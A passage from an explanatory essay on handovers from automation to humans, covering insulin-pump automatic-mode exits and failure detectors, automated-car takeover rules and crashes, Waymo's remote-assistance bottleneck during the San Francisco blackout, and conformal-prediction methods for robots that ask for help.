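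At this point, the user mainly has to give the pump a fingerstick reading. This is most useful as a check on the sensor, since a sensor that reads too high would cause an overdose. It is less useful for finding a failed infusion set, because a high reading confirms that glucose is high but doesn't show why. The fallback may also make things worse for someone whose set is working but who needs more insulin than usual because of illness, since the constant rate is based on their past needs and is probably lower than the maximum they were getting.

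### Why people gave it up

*Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* (Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues, 2019) reports a three-month trial with 105 children aged 7 to 13, in which the pump left automatic mode an average of 5.8 times per child per week. Most exits came from prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration (a fingerstick reading the user enters to correct the sensor). The children still spent a median of 81% of the time in automatic mode, and their time in the target glucose range rose from 56% to 65%. Despite the frequent handovers, none had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) or ketoacidosis during those three months, though their families had training, regular contact with the researchers and an adult with the child at night.

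Ordinary clinics had more trouble keeping people on the system. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 users aged 9 to 61 at Stanford. At least 28% had stopped using automatic mode by three months, and 33% by a year. At a Colorado clinic, 30% of young users stopped within six months, according to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020). Cari Berget, who worked on the study, attributed the difficulty to the "perceived high workload". At Boston Children's Hospital, 16 of 83 users (19%) stopped within months. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, only 10 of 71 children (14%) stopped, but the group's average time in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months.

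It is harder to say how many people left because of the alarms and exits. Of the 26 people at Stanford who had stopped by one year, 16 blamed problems with the sensor, three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low glucose, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports. Lal and colleagues call alarms and calibration a major concern for patients, but their count has no separate category for alarms. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) lists too many calibrations and forced exits from automatic mode as the main reasons in Boston, but gives no number for each. Of the 28 young people who stopped in Colorado, 21 also gave up the glucose sensor, Diabetes Research Connection reports. This suggests much of the burden came from the sensor and not from the dosing algorithm. But the two are hard to separate on the 670G, because a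 neglected sensor leads to an alert and then to an exit.

Many of these alerts correctly indicated that the pump needed a calibration or a blood test. But they concerned the quality of the pump's data, and seldom meant that insulin was failing to reach the body.

The interruptions were probably also worst for the people who had the most to gain. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* describes early studies in which people who started with poorer glucose control later used the algorithm less, possibly because keeping it running took more work. The 670G's rules would help produce this pattern, since prolonged high glucose is one cause of exits. At Stanford, too, use of automatic mode correlated with average glucose. Causation could run in either direction, because good control leads to fewer exits and more time in automatic mode improves control.

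Pilots who tire of an alert can ignore it, as the Voepass crews apparently did, but they keep flying with the same equipment. Pump users can also turn off the automation, but then they lose both the warnings and the better control.

### What the 780G changed

Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022) report in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* that users had cited frequent calibration requests and exits as reasons for quitting the 670G, and that Medtronic designed the next version, the 780G, partly to reduce exits. The 780G can give small correction boluses every five minutes as well as adjust the basal dose. It can correct more aggressively when it detects a meal, and users can choose a target as low as 100 mg/dL.

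Medtronic relaxed the rules for leaving automatic mode as well.

| Condition | 670G | 780G |
|---|---|---|
| Time at maximum delivery before the pump needs a fingerstick reading | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| Time at minimum delivery before the pump needs a fingerstick reading | 2½ hours | 3 to 6 hours, depending on the reason |
| Time at the constant fallback rate before manual mode | 90 minutes | 4 hours |
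| Prolonged high glucose | Alarm ends automatic mode | Not a listed reason for leaving automatic mode |

Medtronic's *Returning to SmartGuard™ feature* lists four reasons for leaving automatic mode: four hours at the fallback rate, four hours with all insulin suspended, a disconnected or disabled sensor, and the user turning the feature off. If a 780G reaches its maximum and the user doesn't respond, it can therefore take eleven hours to switch to manual mode, compared with five and a half on the 670G.

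Once the new pump does send an alert, it is harder to ignore. If the user does not clear the request for a fingerstick reading, the pump beeps or vibrates for the first few minutes, then does both, and sounds a siren after ten minutes. If the reading is above 250 mg/dL, another message tells the user to check the infusion set and test for ketones, the acids that build up in ketoacidosis. This message gives a likely cause and what to do about it, but it appears only if the user has taken a fingerstick reading.

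Exits were much rarer in Carlson and colleagues' trial, where 157 participants aged 14 to 75 averaged 1.2 exits a week and spent 95% of the time in automatic mode. The drop from 5.8 to 1.2 exits somewhat overstates the improvement, because the earlier trial involved younger children. Among adolescents, time in automatic mode rose from a median of 76% in the 670G's trial to a mean of 94% with the new system, and among adults it rose from 88% to 95%. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a trial, FLAIR, that compared the two systems directly in adolescents and young adults. The newer system kept users in the target range for longer and sent fewer alerts, with a similar amount of low glucose.

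Results outside trials are also good. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* covers about 36,000 people who used the pump with a newer sensor that needs no calibration. They spent over 90% of the time in automatic mode and averaged 0.1 exits from it a day, or less than one a week. The 107 users in *MiniMed 780G™ advanced hybrid closed-loop system performance in Egyptian patients* made slightly more than half of their weekly exits by choice.

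In Carlson and colleagues' trial, the most common reasons for exits from automatic mode were users turning it off, missed calibrations and expired sensors. Prolonged high glucose, a leading cause on the 670G, was no longer among them. Part of this change must come from better glucose control, because participants spent less time above 250 mg/dL than before (4.6% compared with 6.2%). But relaxing the exit rules would also have reduced exits, even if nobody's glucose control had improved. The trial cannot separate the two effects, so it is unclear whether people lost useful warnings along with the useless ones.

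No participant had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis while using the full system. But the trial covered only about 55 person-years, so having no cases of ketoacidosis is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per 100 users a year. The trial also excluded anyone who had had ketoacidosis in the previous six months. The results are good evidence that fewer exits did no obvious harm, but the trial was too small to show whether the longer time limits delay the discovery of failed infusion sets.

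### Comparing the insulin with the glucose

A better warning of a failed infusion set would use both the commanded insulin doses and the glucose readings that the pump already records.

| | Insulin near the usual amount | Insulin well above the usual amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Glucose near its usual level** | Working normally | Compensating for some extra need or loss |
| **Glucose high and rising** | Probably too little insulin for a meal | Insulin may not be reaching the body |

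An alarm based on glucose alone cannot distinguish the two cells in the bottom row. Someone who took too little insulin for lunch needs more, but someone with a failed infusion set needs a new set before more insulin will help.

Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*, built a detector on this principle. It compares the past hour with the past 24 hours, so each person serves as their own baseline. For glucose, it adds up how far the hourly average exceeds the daily one and for how long, and resets to zero when the hourly average falls below. For insulin, it estimates how much is active in the blood, allowing for the time insulin takes to get there from under the skin, and calculates

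(average over the past hour ÷ average over the past 24 hours) − 1.

The alarm sounds only if this figure is above 0.4 (more than 40% more insulin than usual), the glucose total is above its threshold, and glucose is still rising. The glucose total reaches its threshold in ten minutes when the hourly average is only 10 mg/dL above the daily one, so when the alarm stays silent, it is probably mostly because of the other two conditions.

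The researchers chose these settings using data from 20 people and then tested them on two other groups. In the larger group, 18 people wore 49 infusion sets, and 15 of the sets failed. The detector caught 73% of the failures and raised 0.27 false alarms per person per day. The median alarm came three and a half hours after the estimated start of the failure, when glucose had already reached about 300 mg/dL. That is too late to prevent high glucose, but the detected failures lasted 10.6 hours on average, so a live alarm could have shortened them by several hours. The missed failures lasted 4.9 hours on average, and the detector might have caught some of them if clinical staff had not stepped in first.

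The new detector had only a small advantage over a simple glucose alarm. On the same data, an alarm at 305 mg/dL also caught 73% of failures, with a median delay of 225 minutes instead of 210 and 0.33 false alarms a day. The new detector gave about one fewer false alarm every two and a half weeks. The comparison slightly favors the simple alarm, because only that alarm had been tuned on these data.

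One reason may be that these people used ordinary pumps, which do not raise the basal dose when glucose climbs. The insulin figure increases only if the user notices the problem and takes more. In a closed loop the algorithm responds every time, so its growing correction should be a stronger clue. Nineteen people later tried a detector at home while an automatic system controlled their insulin. It caught 22 of 25 failures in real time, with 0.22 false alarms a day. With ordinary pumps, the figures were 11 of 15 failures and 0.27 false alarms a day. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few failures it could be chance.

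A rate of 0.27 false alarms a day is high when real failures are rare. In Howsmon and colleagues' larger test group, that rate produced about 74 false alarms against 11 correct ones, so roughly one alarm in eight pointed to a failed set. Among people who recorded their meals, 80% of the false alarms came within two hours of eating. A large meal with a large bolus raises both insulin and glucose for a while, just as a failed set does. These alarms still had some use, since median glucose at the time was 292 mg/dL and the person probably needed more insulin anyway.

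For someone using a 780G, a detector with this false-alarm rate would add nearly two interruptions a week to the existing 1.2 exits. That would undo much of what Medtronic gained by making the system quieter. Meneghetti and Del Favero (2022), in *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection Algorithms to Alert Patients Using Sensor Augmented Pump*, report a more tolerable rate. Their method looks for unusual patterns in the data and doesn't need labelled examples of failures. It caught 15 of 20 failures with 0.08 false alarms a day, or about one every twelve days. On average, it sounded about two hours before people replaced the failed set. If those figures hold up in larger groups, the extra interruptions might be worth it. The response is also simple, because the user replaces the set whatever the fault is.

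None of this yet provides warning before the pump loses control of glucose. Howsmon and colleagues' detector requires glucose to be high and rising, so it would not sound in the earlier example where half the insulin leaks away and the pump makes up the difference. Cescon and colleagues tried to predict failures days ahead, but caught only about half of them and raised many false alarms. An alarm based on extra insulin alone would also sound for illness, stress or an inactive weekend. A pump could instead display its current delivery as a share of the maximum, next to the user's normal share at that time of day. Users would have to look at the display, but they could then see the margin shrinking without another alarm.

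## Automated cars that call for a human

Some automated cars signal the person in the driver's seat to take over. That person may have only a few seconds to respond, possibly at motorway speed, whereas a pump user who sleeps through an alert usually has hours to correct the problem. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so it sends a query to a remote support centre.

Engineers sort these systems by level of automation. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver as long as it stays within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city.

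### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. In January 2023, an amendment raised the maximum speed from the original 60 km/h to 130 km/h. While the system is active, it must handle every situation, including its own failures. The regulation calls a request for the driver to take over a "transition demand" and lists what must trigger one.

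| Trigger | When the request must start |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as the exit from a motorway | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does not respond |
| An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings | As soon as the system detects it |
| A failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation | As soon as the system detects it |
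| The driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second | At once |
| The driver seems unavailable | After no more than 15 seconds of a separate warning |

A driver counts as available only if they have shown at least two signs of attention in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberately moving their head. The car therefore checks whether the person receiving its signal is attentive, which the aircraft and the pumps did not do.

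The car keeps driving while it waits for a response, though it may slow down. It turns off whatever the driver was watching on the built-in screens, and it must intensify the request within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no earlier than ten seconds after the request started. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights, brakes at up to about 4 metres per second squared and heads for the safest stopping place it can reach. A car that cannot change lanes by itself stops in its own lane.

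At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and then needs another 163 metres to stop at that rate of braking. The request therefore has to start more than half a kilometre before a planned event, unless the car slows down while it waits. At 60 km/h, 200 metres is enough.

Unplanned events are harder to handle because the car may detect them too late to give the driver ten seconds' warning. If the sensors first detect roadworks 200 metres ahead at 130 km/h, the car will reach them in five and a half seconds. The regulation requires the car to wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, but this does not guarantee the driver ten seconds before the danger. The regulation therefore makes the car responsible for avoiding a collision. If one is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary, whether or not the driver has responded.

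This is better than an autopilot that disconnects suddenly, because the automation keeps control until the driver takes it or the car has stopped. But most of the triggers are events, and few measure how close the system is getting to its limits. The closest thing to a gradual signal is the car's speed, which the system must limit to what its sensors can support in the current conditions. A driver who notices the car slowing in heavy rain has a hint, well before any request to take over, that the system is having difficulty.

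### How long drivers need

Most drivers can take the wheel within ten seconds. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 experiments and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average. Many of those experiments staged an emergency, which makes people hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) gave 26 people in a simulator non-urgent requests to take over. Drivers typically took about four and a half seconds, or six if they had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

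The slowest drivers matter most. Some would still have been putting down their magazines when a car following Regulation No. 157 began to brake. They could still take over during the manoeuvre, which would last about nine more seconds if the car were travelling at 130 km/h.

Drivers can also take the wheel before they understand the traffic. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. The viewers then placed the other cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. Their placement of the cars stopped improving once clips reached about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speed was still improving at 20 seconds. These people had nothing to do except watch, so a driver looking up from a phone would probably do no better. A driver who takes over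 after five seconds may therefore be steering before knowing how fast the car behind is closing. This is a good reason for the car to request a takeover early and keep driving for as long as it safely can.

### Warnings just before impact

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so Regulation No. 157 does not apply to it and the driver must supervise it constantly. In June 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes for which the agency had video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In eleven crashes with more detailed data, none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

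The first figure shows that the disengagement was useless as a warning. An attentive driver had time to brake, but had to notice the hazard without help from the car. The figure does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off in time to escape blame, as some people concluded. Switching off would not have hidden the crashes from the agency either, because US reporting rules cover any crash in which such a system was active during the previous 30 seconds.

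A crash in China shows that a quick response may not be enough either. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui province, with its driver-assistance system on, when it reached roadworks that closed its side of the road. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the system detected the obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver was steering and braking about a second later, but the car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning, at roughly 97 km/h. Three students died.

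That driver reacted faster than most people in the experiments. Even braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs four seconds and 65 metres to stop from 116 km/h, so the warning left almost no time to react. To give ten seconds' notice, the system would have had to recognise the closure from more than 320 metres away. Some minutes earlier, the car had also warned the driver about keeping hands on the wheel, but such a reminder does not indicate that the road ahead is closed.

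Regulators have responded mainly by trying to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to make alerts more prominent and add checks on the driver. The following April NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had gone far enough, partly because crashes had continued. In April 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do and tightened its control over software updates. In September it published a draft safety standard that would require Level 2 systems to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. United Nations Regulation No. 171 now sets minimum requirements for these driver-assistance systems, which fall outside No. 157.

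More attentive drivers would probably have prevented many of the Tesla crashes, since the hazards were visible for eight seconds beforehand. But rules requiring drivers to pay attention do little to lengthen the warning, which depends on how early a system can detect that it will not cope.

### The San Francisco power cut

When a Waymo taxi is uncertain how to proceed, it can stop and request advice from a remote assistance agent, so it does not need to regain a distracted driver's attention. The agent does not drive the car, and the car's software determines whether to follow the advice. This removes most of the time pressure on the human, but it creates a different problem when many cars request help at the same time.

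On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution. At a hearing recorded in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer said that the company had designed the checks to favour asking, and that this had worked in earlier, smaller outages.

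A later filing by Waymo (2026) gives the sequence of events. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but for several hours the cars crossed them without notable trouble. At about 3 pm the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at intersections, and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

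Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco points out, so some accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stranded cars. The count also includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers, so it overstates how often a car was waiting at a dark signal. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

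Those delays still hindered emergency services. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that one Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and at least two others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times, and according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California law gave operators until 1 July 2026 to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds.

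The city and the company give different times for the start of the trouble. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told supervisors that it had problems with the cars "almost immediately". Waymo dates the surge in requests to 5 pm. Both could be right, since cars can obstruct a street without sending an unusual number of requests. Almost an hour passed between the surge and the decision to suspend the service.

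### A queue that works until everyone joins it

Whether a support centre can cope depends on how many staff it has, how many requests it gets and how long each one takes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, found that none of them would disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo wrote in a letter to Senator Markey that an answer arrives on average in "a matter of seconds".

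Suppose each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds. Seventy agents can then answer 8,400 requests an hour. If every car in the fleet is on the road and sends one request an hour, the agents receive 3,000 requests an hour, which keeps 25 of them busy on average.

Call centres use the Erlang C formula to work out how often a caller has to wait. If *N* is the number of agents and *A* is the average number needed to handle the load, the chance of waiting is

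*W* / (*S* + *W*), where *W* = (*A*^*N* / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*)

and *S* is the sum of *A*^*k* / *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. With 70 agents and 30-second answers, the results are as follows.

| Requests per car per hour | Agents needed on average | Share of requests that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | Practically none |
| 2 | 50 | About 0.5% |
| 2.6 | 65 | About 44% |
| 2.8 or more | 70 or more | All, eventually, as the queue keeps growing |

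Service barely changes when requests double from one to two an hour, but it collapses before they reach three. A manager who watched only waiting times would see little sign of trouble until most of the spare capacity had gone. The support centre can therefore hide growing strain, much as an autopilot does.

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, but in a power cut they have a common cause. If 800 cars in San Francisco all requested help at the same moment, the 70 agents would answer them in twelve rounds. The last car would wait six minutes for an answer, and 520 would wait more than two minutes. If the whole fleet of 3,000 requested help at once, the last answer would take more than 21 minutes.

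Requests would continue after the first answer, because a car that moves on soon reaches another dark signal. Suppose that each of the 800 cars drives for two minutes and then requests help again. Without delays, they would send about 400 requests a minute. The other 2,200 cars, still sending one request an hour each, would use about 37 of the 140 answers available each minute, leaving 103 for San Francisco. Because a waiting car does not send another request, the queue would level off, with each car getting an answer about every eight minutes. Each car would then drive for two minutes and stand still for nearly six.

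These assumptions are deliberately harsh. The 829 cars were not all in the area at once, and they did not ask for help at every signal. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have handled them all in about 50 minutes. So the day's total would not have overwhelmed the centre if answers were as quick as usual. Either the requests came in a burst, or each took much longer than normal, or many agents were busy with other work or not certified for these questions. Waymo describes a "concentrated spike", which supports the first explanation, but agents may also have needed more time to judge a dark and crowded intersection. At five minutes each, 7,000 requests would have taken 70 agents more than eight hours.

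Goodall (2024) used a figure of five minutes for a similar calculation on a national scale in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*. He assumed that automated cars did all the driving in the United States and needed help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. Then 19,072 operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But about 147,000 cars are on the road in Boston at any moment, so if all of them needed help at once, Boston alone would overwhelm the national workforce. The 2018 rate is old, and disengagements are not the same as requests for advice, but the result hardly depends on either, because a shared cause can make all the cars need help at once, however rarely they need it on a normal day.

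A bigger fleet does not solve the problem of many cars calling for help at once. When requests are independent, growth makes a support centre's work steadier, because busy and quiet cars average out. Random variation is typically about 5 agents either way (20%) for an average load of 25 agents, and about 50 (2%) for a load of 2,500. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) analyses remote support centres where requests arrive in large batches. The batches it describes arise when one car's question creates many small tasks for different agents, but its mathematics covers batches that grow in proportion to the staff, and those bursts do not average out. If a company doubles both its fleet and its staff, a power cut will affect twice as many cars and leave the same proportional shortage of agents.

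### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since given its operators a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars there receive this as context and send fewer requests about dark signals, which agents previously had to answer separately for each car. Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests so that staff can step in sooner.

The earlier calculation suggests that the regional marker is probably the more important change. If cars asked at only one dark signal in five, the 800 cars would send at most 80 requests a minute, and the agents could keep up. Without the marker, Waymo would need about 220 agents on duty to answer every request promptly, more than three times its published number. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not give numbers.

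Because the marker makes cars ask for permission less often, a car is more likely to proceed when an agent would have told it to wait. Waymo says the change lets cars cross "more decisively", but it has not published how often agents had been refusing permission. If agents almost always gave it, the requests were mostly unnecessary and dropping them adds little risk. If agents were catching real mistakes, the change has reduced the risk of traffic jams but increased the risk of collisions.

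Another change the company described at the hearing was a triage system for deciding which problems to deal with first. This could help because the car that has waited longest may not be the right one to release first. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. A car blocking an ambulance ought to get even higher priority.

The automated-vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but the two overlap here because the cars stood and waited for an answer, as their designers had intended. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. That would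 be a tougher test than another blackout, because an earthquake might knock out traffic signals, block roads with debris and cut mobile networks all at once, and no single message to the fleet would answer the questions that followed.

### The cliff-edge argument

Some researchers think designers should avoid these handovers altogether. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) propose the "cliff-edge principle", under which a person stays in active control of a task until automation can do all of it without a human fallback, and then automation takes over in one step. They object to automating driving gradually, which leaves people with whatever the automation cannot yet do.

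Young and Stanton argue that drivers come to rely on automation that almost always works, stop paying close attention and lose practice, so they are least prepared on the rare occasions when they have to act. Improving the automation can make this worse by making those occasions rarer. Young and Stanton do not object to automating tasks that need little conscious thought, such as stability control. They would also keep the new sensors but use them to inform the driver. Adaptive cruise control, for instance, measures the distance and relative speed of the car in front. A carmaker could show those measurements to the driver, or use them for warnings, and leave the driver in charge of the speed.

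The Tesla and Xiaomi crashes support this argument. In both, the design relied on someone with little to do noticing a hazard or responding to a very late warning. Better alerts would help slightly, but they cannot give the driver more time than is left when the system detects the hazard.

Young and Stanton acknowledge that it may be decades before cars can drive with no human fallback. They also cite modelling which suggests that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reasonably doubt that such estimates fully count the harm done by bad handovers. But if partly automated cars are safer overall, even counting handover crashes, delaying them will lead to more deaths. Research on the psychology of handovers can't establish whether they are safer without crash data for each system.

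Others reply that the full automation the principle requires may never arrive. Daw and colleagues expect driverless cars to keep needing human help because roads produce too many unusual situations to foresee. They cite John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, who said in 2018 that automated cars would never be able to drive in all conditions. On this view, some handovers are unavoidable and the task is to make them safe.

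Waymo's experience supports the reply. The company took the driver out in one step, much as the cliff-edge principle recommends, although it still needed people to answer questions. Its agents have a much easier job than a Tesla driver, because they are at work waiting for requests and the car is often standing still when they answer. The cliff-edge argument is strongest against handovers to an inattentive person in a moving car, and much weaker when the car can stay safe until help comes.

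Regulation No. 157 requires the car to stop safely if the driver never responds. The truck company Aurora takes the same approach to remote help. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that a missing answer should not affect safety, because the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose contact with the support centre, and most of their requests resolve themselves before an agent replies. At the dark signals, however, the cars waited because the connection was working and the answer was only late.

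A time limit on the wait would have helped. When it ran out, a car would move to the kerb or take its turn as at any other four-way stop. Designers would also have to judge that fallback by what happens when a whole fleet uses it. Under Regulation No. 157, a private car may stop in a traffic lane when it has no better option. One taxi doing this is a nuisance, but several hundred doing it in the same hour can close the streets that fire engines need.

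## Robots that ask when they are unsure which action is right

Waymo designed its cars' checks to favour asking. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses data to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask. The user chooses a success rate, say 85%, and a statistical procedure calculates how unsure the robot may be before it must consult a person.

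Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal. The language model writes four candidate actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right, and the probability it gives each letter is that action's score. Scoring single letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

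Language models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, avoids this problem by comparing new scores with scores from past cases where the right answer is known.

### Working out the cut-off

Suppose researchers collect nine scenarios, label the right action in each, and record the score the model gave it. From highest to lowest, the scores are

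0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.31, 0.12.

They want the robot's shortlist to contain the right action 80% of the time. They multiply 9 + 1 by 0.8, which gives 8, and take the eighth score, 0.31, as the cut-off. In a new scenario the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.31. If the plastic bowl scores 0.48 and the metal one 0.40, both stay on the shortlist and the robot asks which to use. If the plastic bowl scores 0.85, it is the only one left and the robot goes ahead. The robot also asks if no action reaches the cut-off.

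The method works because the right action in the new scenario also has a score. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other nine, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It is at least 0.31 in eight of those places, so it has an eight in ten chance of being that high. This is true however good or bad the language model is.

With *N* examples and an allowed failure rate of ε, the position to count to is (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. A 95% success rate requires at least 19 examples. With only nine, the formula gives the tenth position, which does not exist, so the robot would have to keep every action and always ask.

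The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine scenarios that the researchers might have collected. About one set in ten would give a cut-off with a true rate below 63%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and made the cut-off stricter, so that 99% of sets of that size would meet the target. Meeting an 85% target this way means aiming for roughly 89%.

Tasks with several steps need a further change, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one example and give it the lowest score among its steps. If the right actions score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the sequence scores 0.4.

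### What KnowNo guarantees

KnowNo guarantees that the robot, with human help, will complete at least the chosen share of tasks. The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration examples and the person picks the right action whenever it is on the shortlist. The text given to the model must also describe the relevant objects correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the action.

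Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds actions to the shortlist, starting with the most likely, until the model's probabilities for them add up to a set total. They adjusted that total so that both methods planned equally well in simulation, then compared how often each asked for help on real robots.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
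| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | – |
| Sorting food in several steps | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% of trials |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | – |

The target success rates were 85% in the kitchen and 75% for sorting. KnowNo's plans met both targets, but the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks because it could not always carry out a correct plan. The reduction in help is worthwhile, though the robot still asked for help in most trials. Some of these requests were unavoidable because the researchers had deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous.

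The guarantee covers how often the robot succeeds, not how often it asks for help, so a robot that always asked would satisfy it. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the plans were still right 87% of the time, but the help rate rose to 86%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how often the robot is right when it acts alone. In 100 kitchen trials at the reported help rate, the robot would act alone in 33. An 85% success target allows 15 failures, and all of them could be among those 33. If they were, a supervisor who took the lack of a question as a sign of competence would be wrong nearly half the time.

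### Unsure or unable

With KnowNo, a robot asks mostly about what the person wants. A robot may understand an instruction perfectly and still be unable to fit a block into a hole. KnowNo cannot report this kind of limit because it assumes the robot can carry out any plan.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped that assumption. Their robot samples ten movement sequences from its policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements. A second network predicts what the cameras would show after each one. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes these outcomes in words and scores how well each fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction then produces a shortlist. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the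 above" remains, it asks a person to take over the arm and learns from the correction.

When the robot had to place a cup in a bin, a person intervened during 6% of the time steps. The figure was 10% when a person watched and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot requested help whenever several versions of its policy disagreed. When it had to insert a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26% respectively. Disagreement is a poor reason to ask for help, since the versions may each choose a different good way to grasp a cup.

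The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because a spoken question counted as only one time step. The tests were also small, with only 20 ambiguous instructions, so the 15-percentage-point rise in success from asking questions amounts to three trials. The guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of the predicted outcomes.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) also covers the role of the person who receives the request. It describes a navigating robot that uses its own progress and past requests to learn when help is likely to be useful. The operator's expertise is one of the hidden factors in that decision, so the robot could learn not to call someone who cannot help.

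### Detecting failure during a movement

KnowNo asks before an action begins, but a cup can slip while the arm is moving. Runtime failure detectors therefore recalculate a score throughout the task and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Two detectors from 2025, FAIL-Detect and SAFE, base their scores on different evidence.

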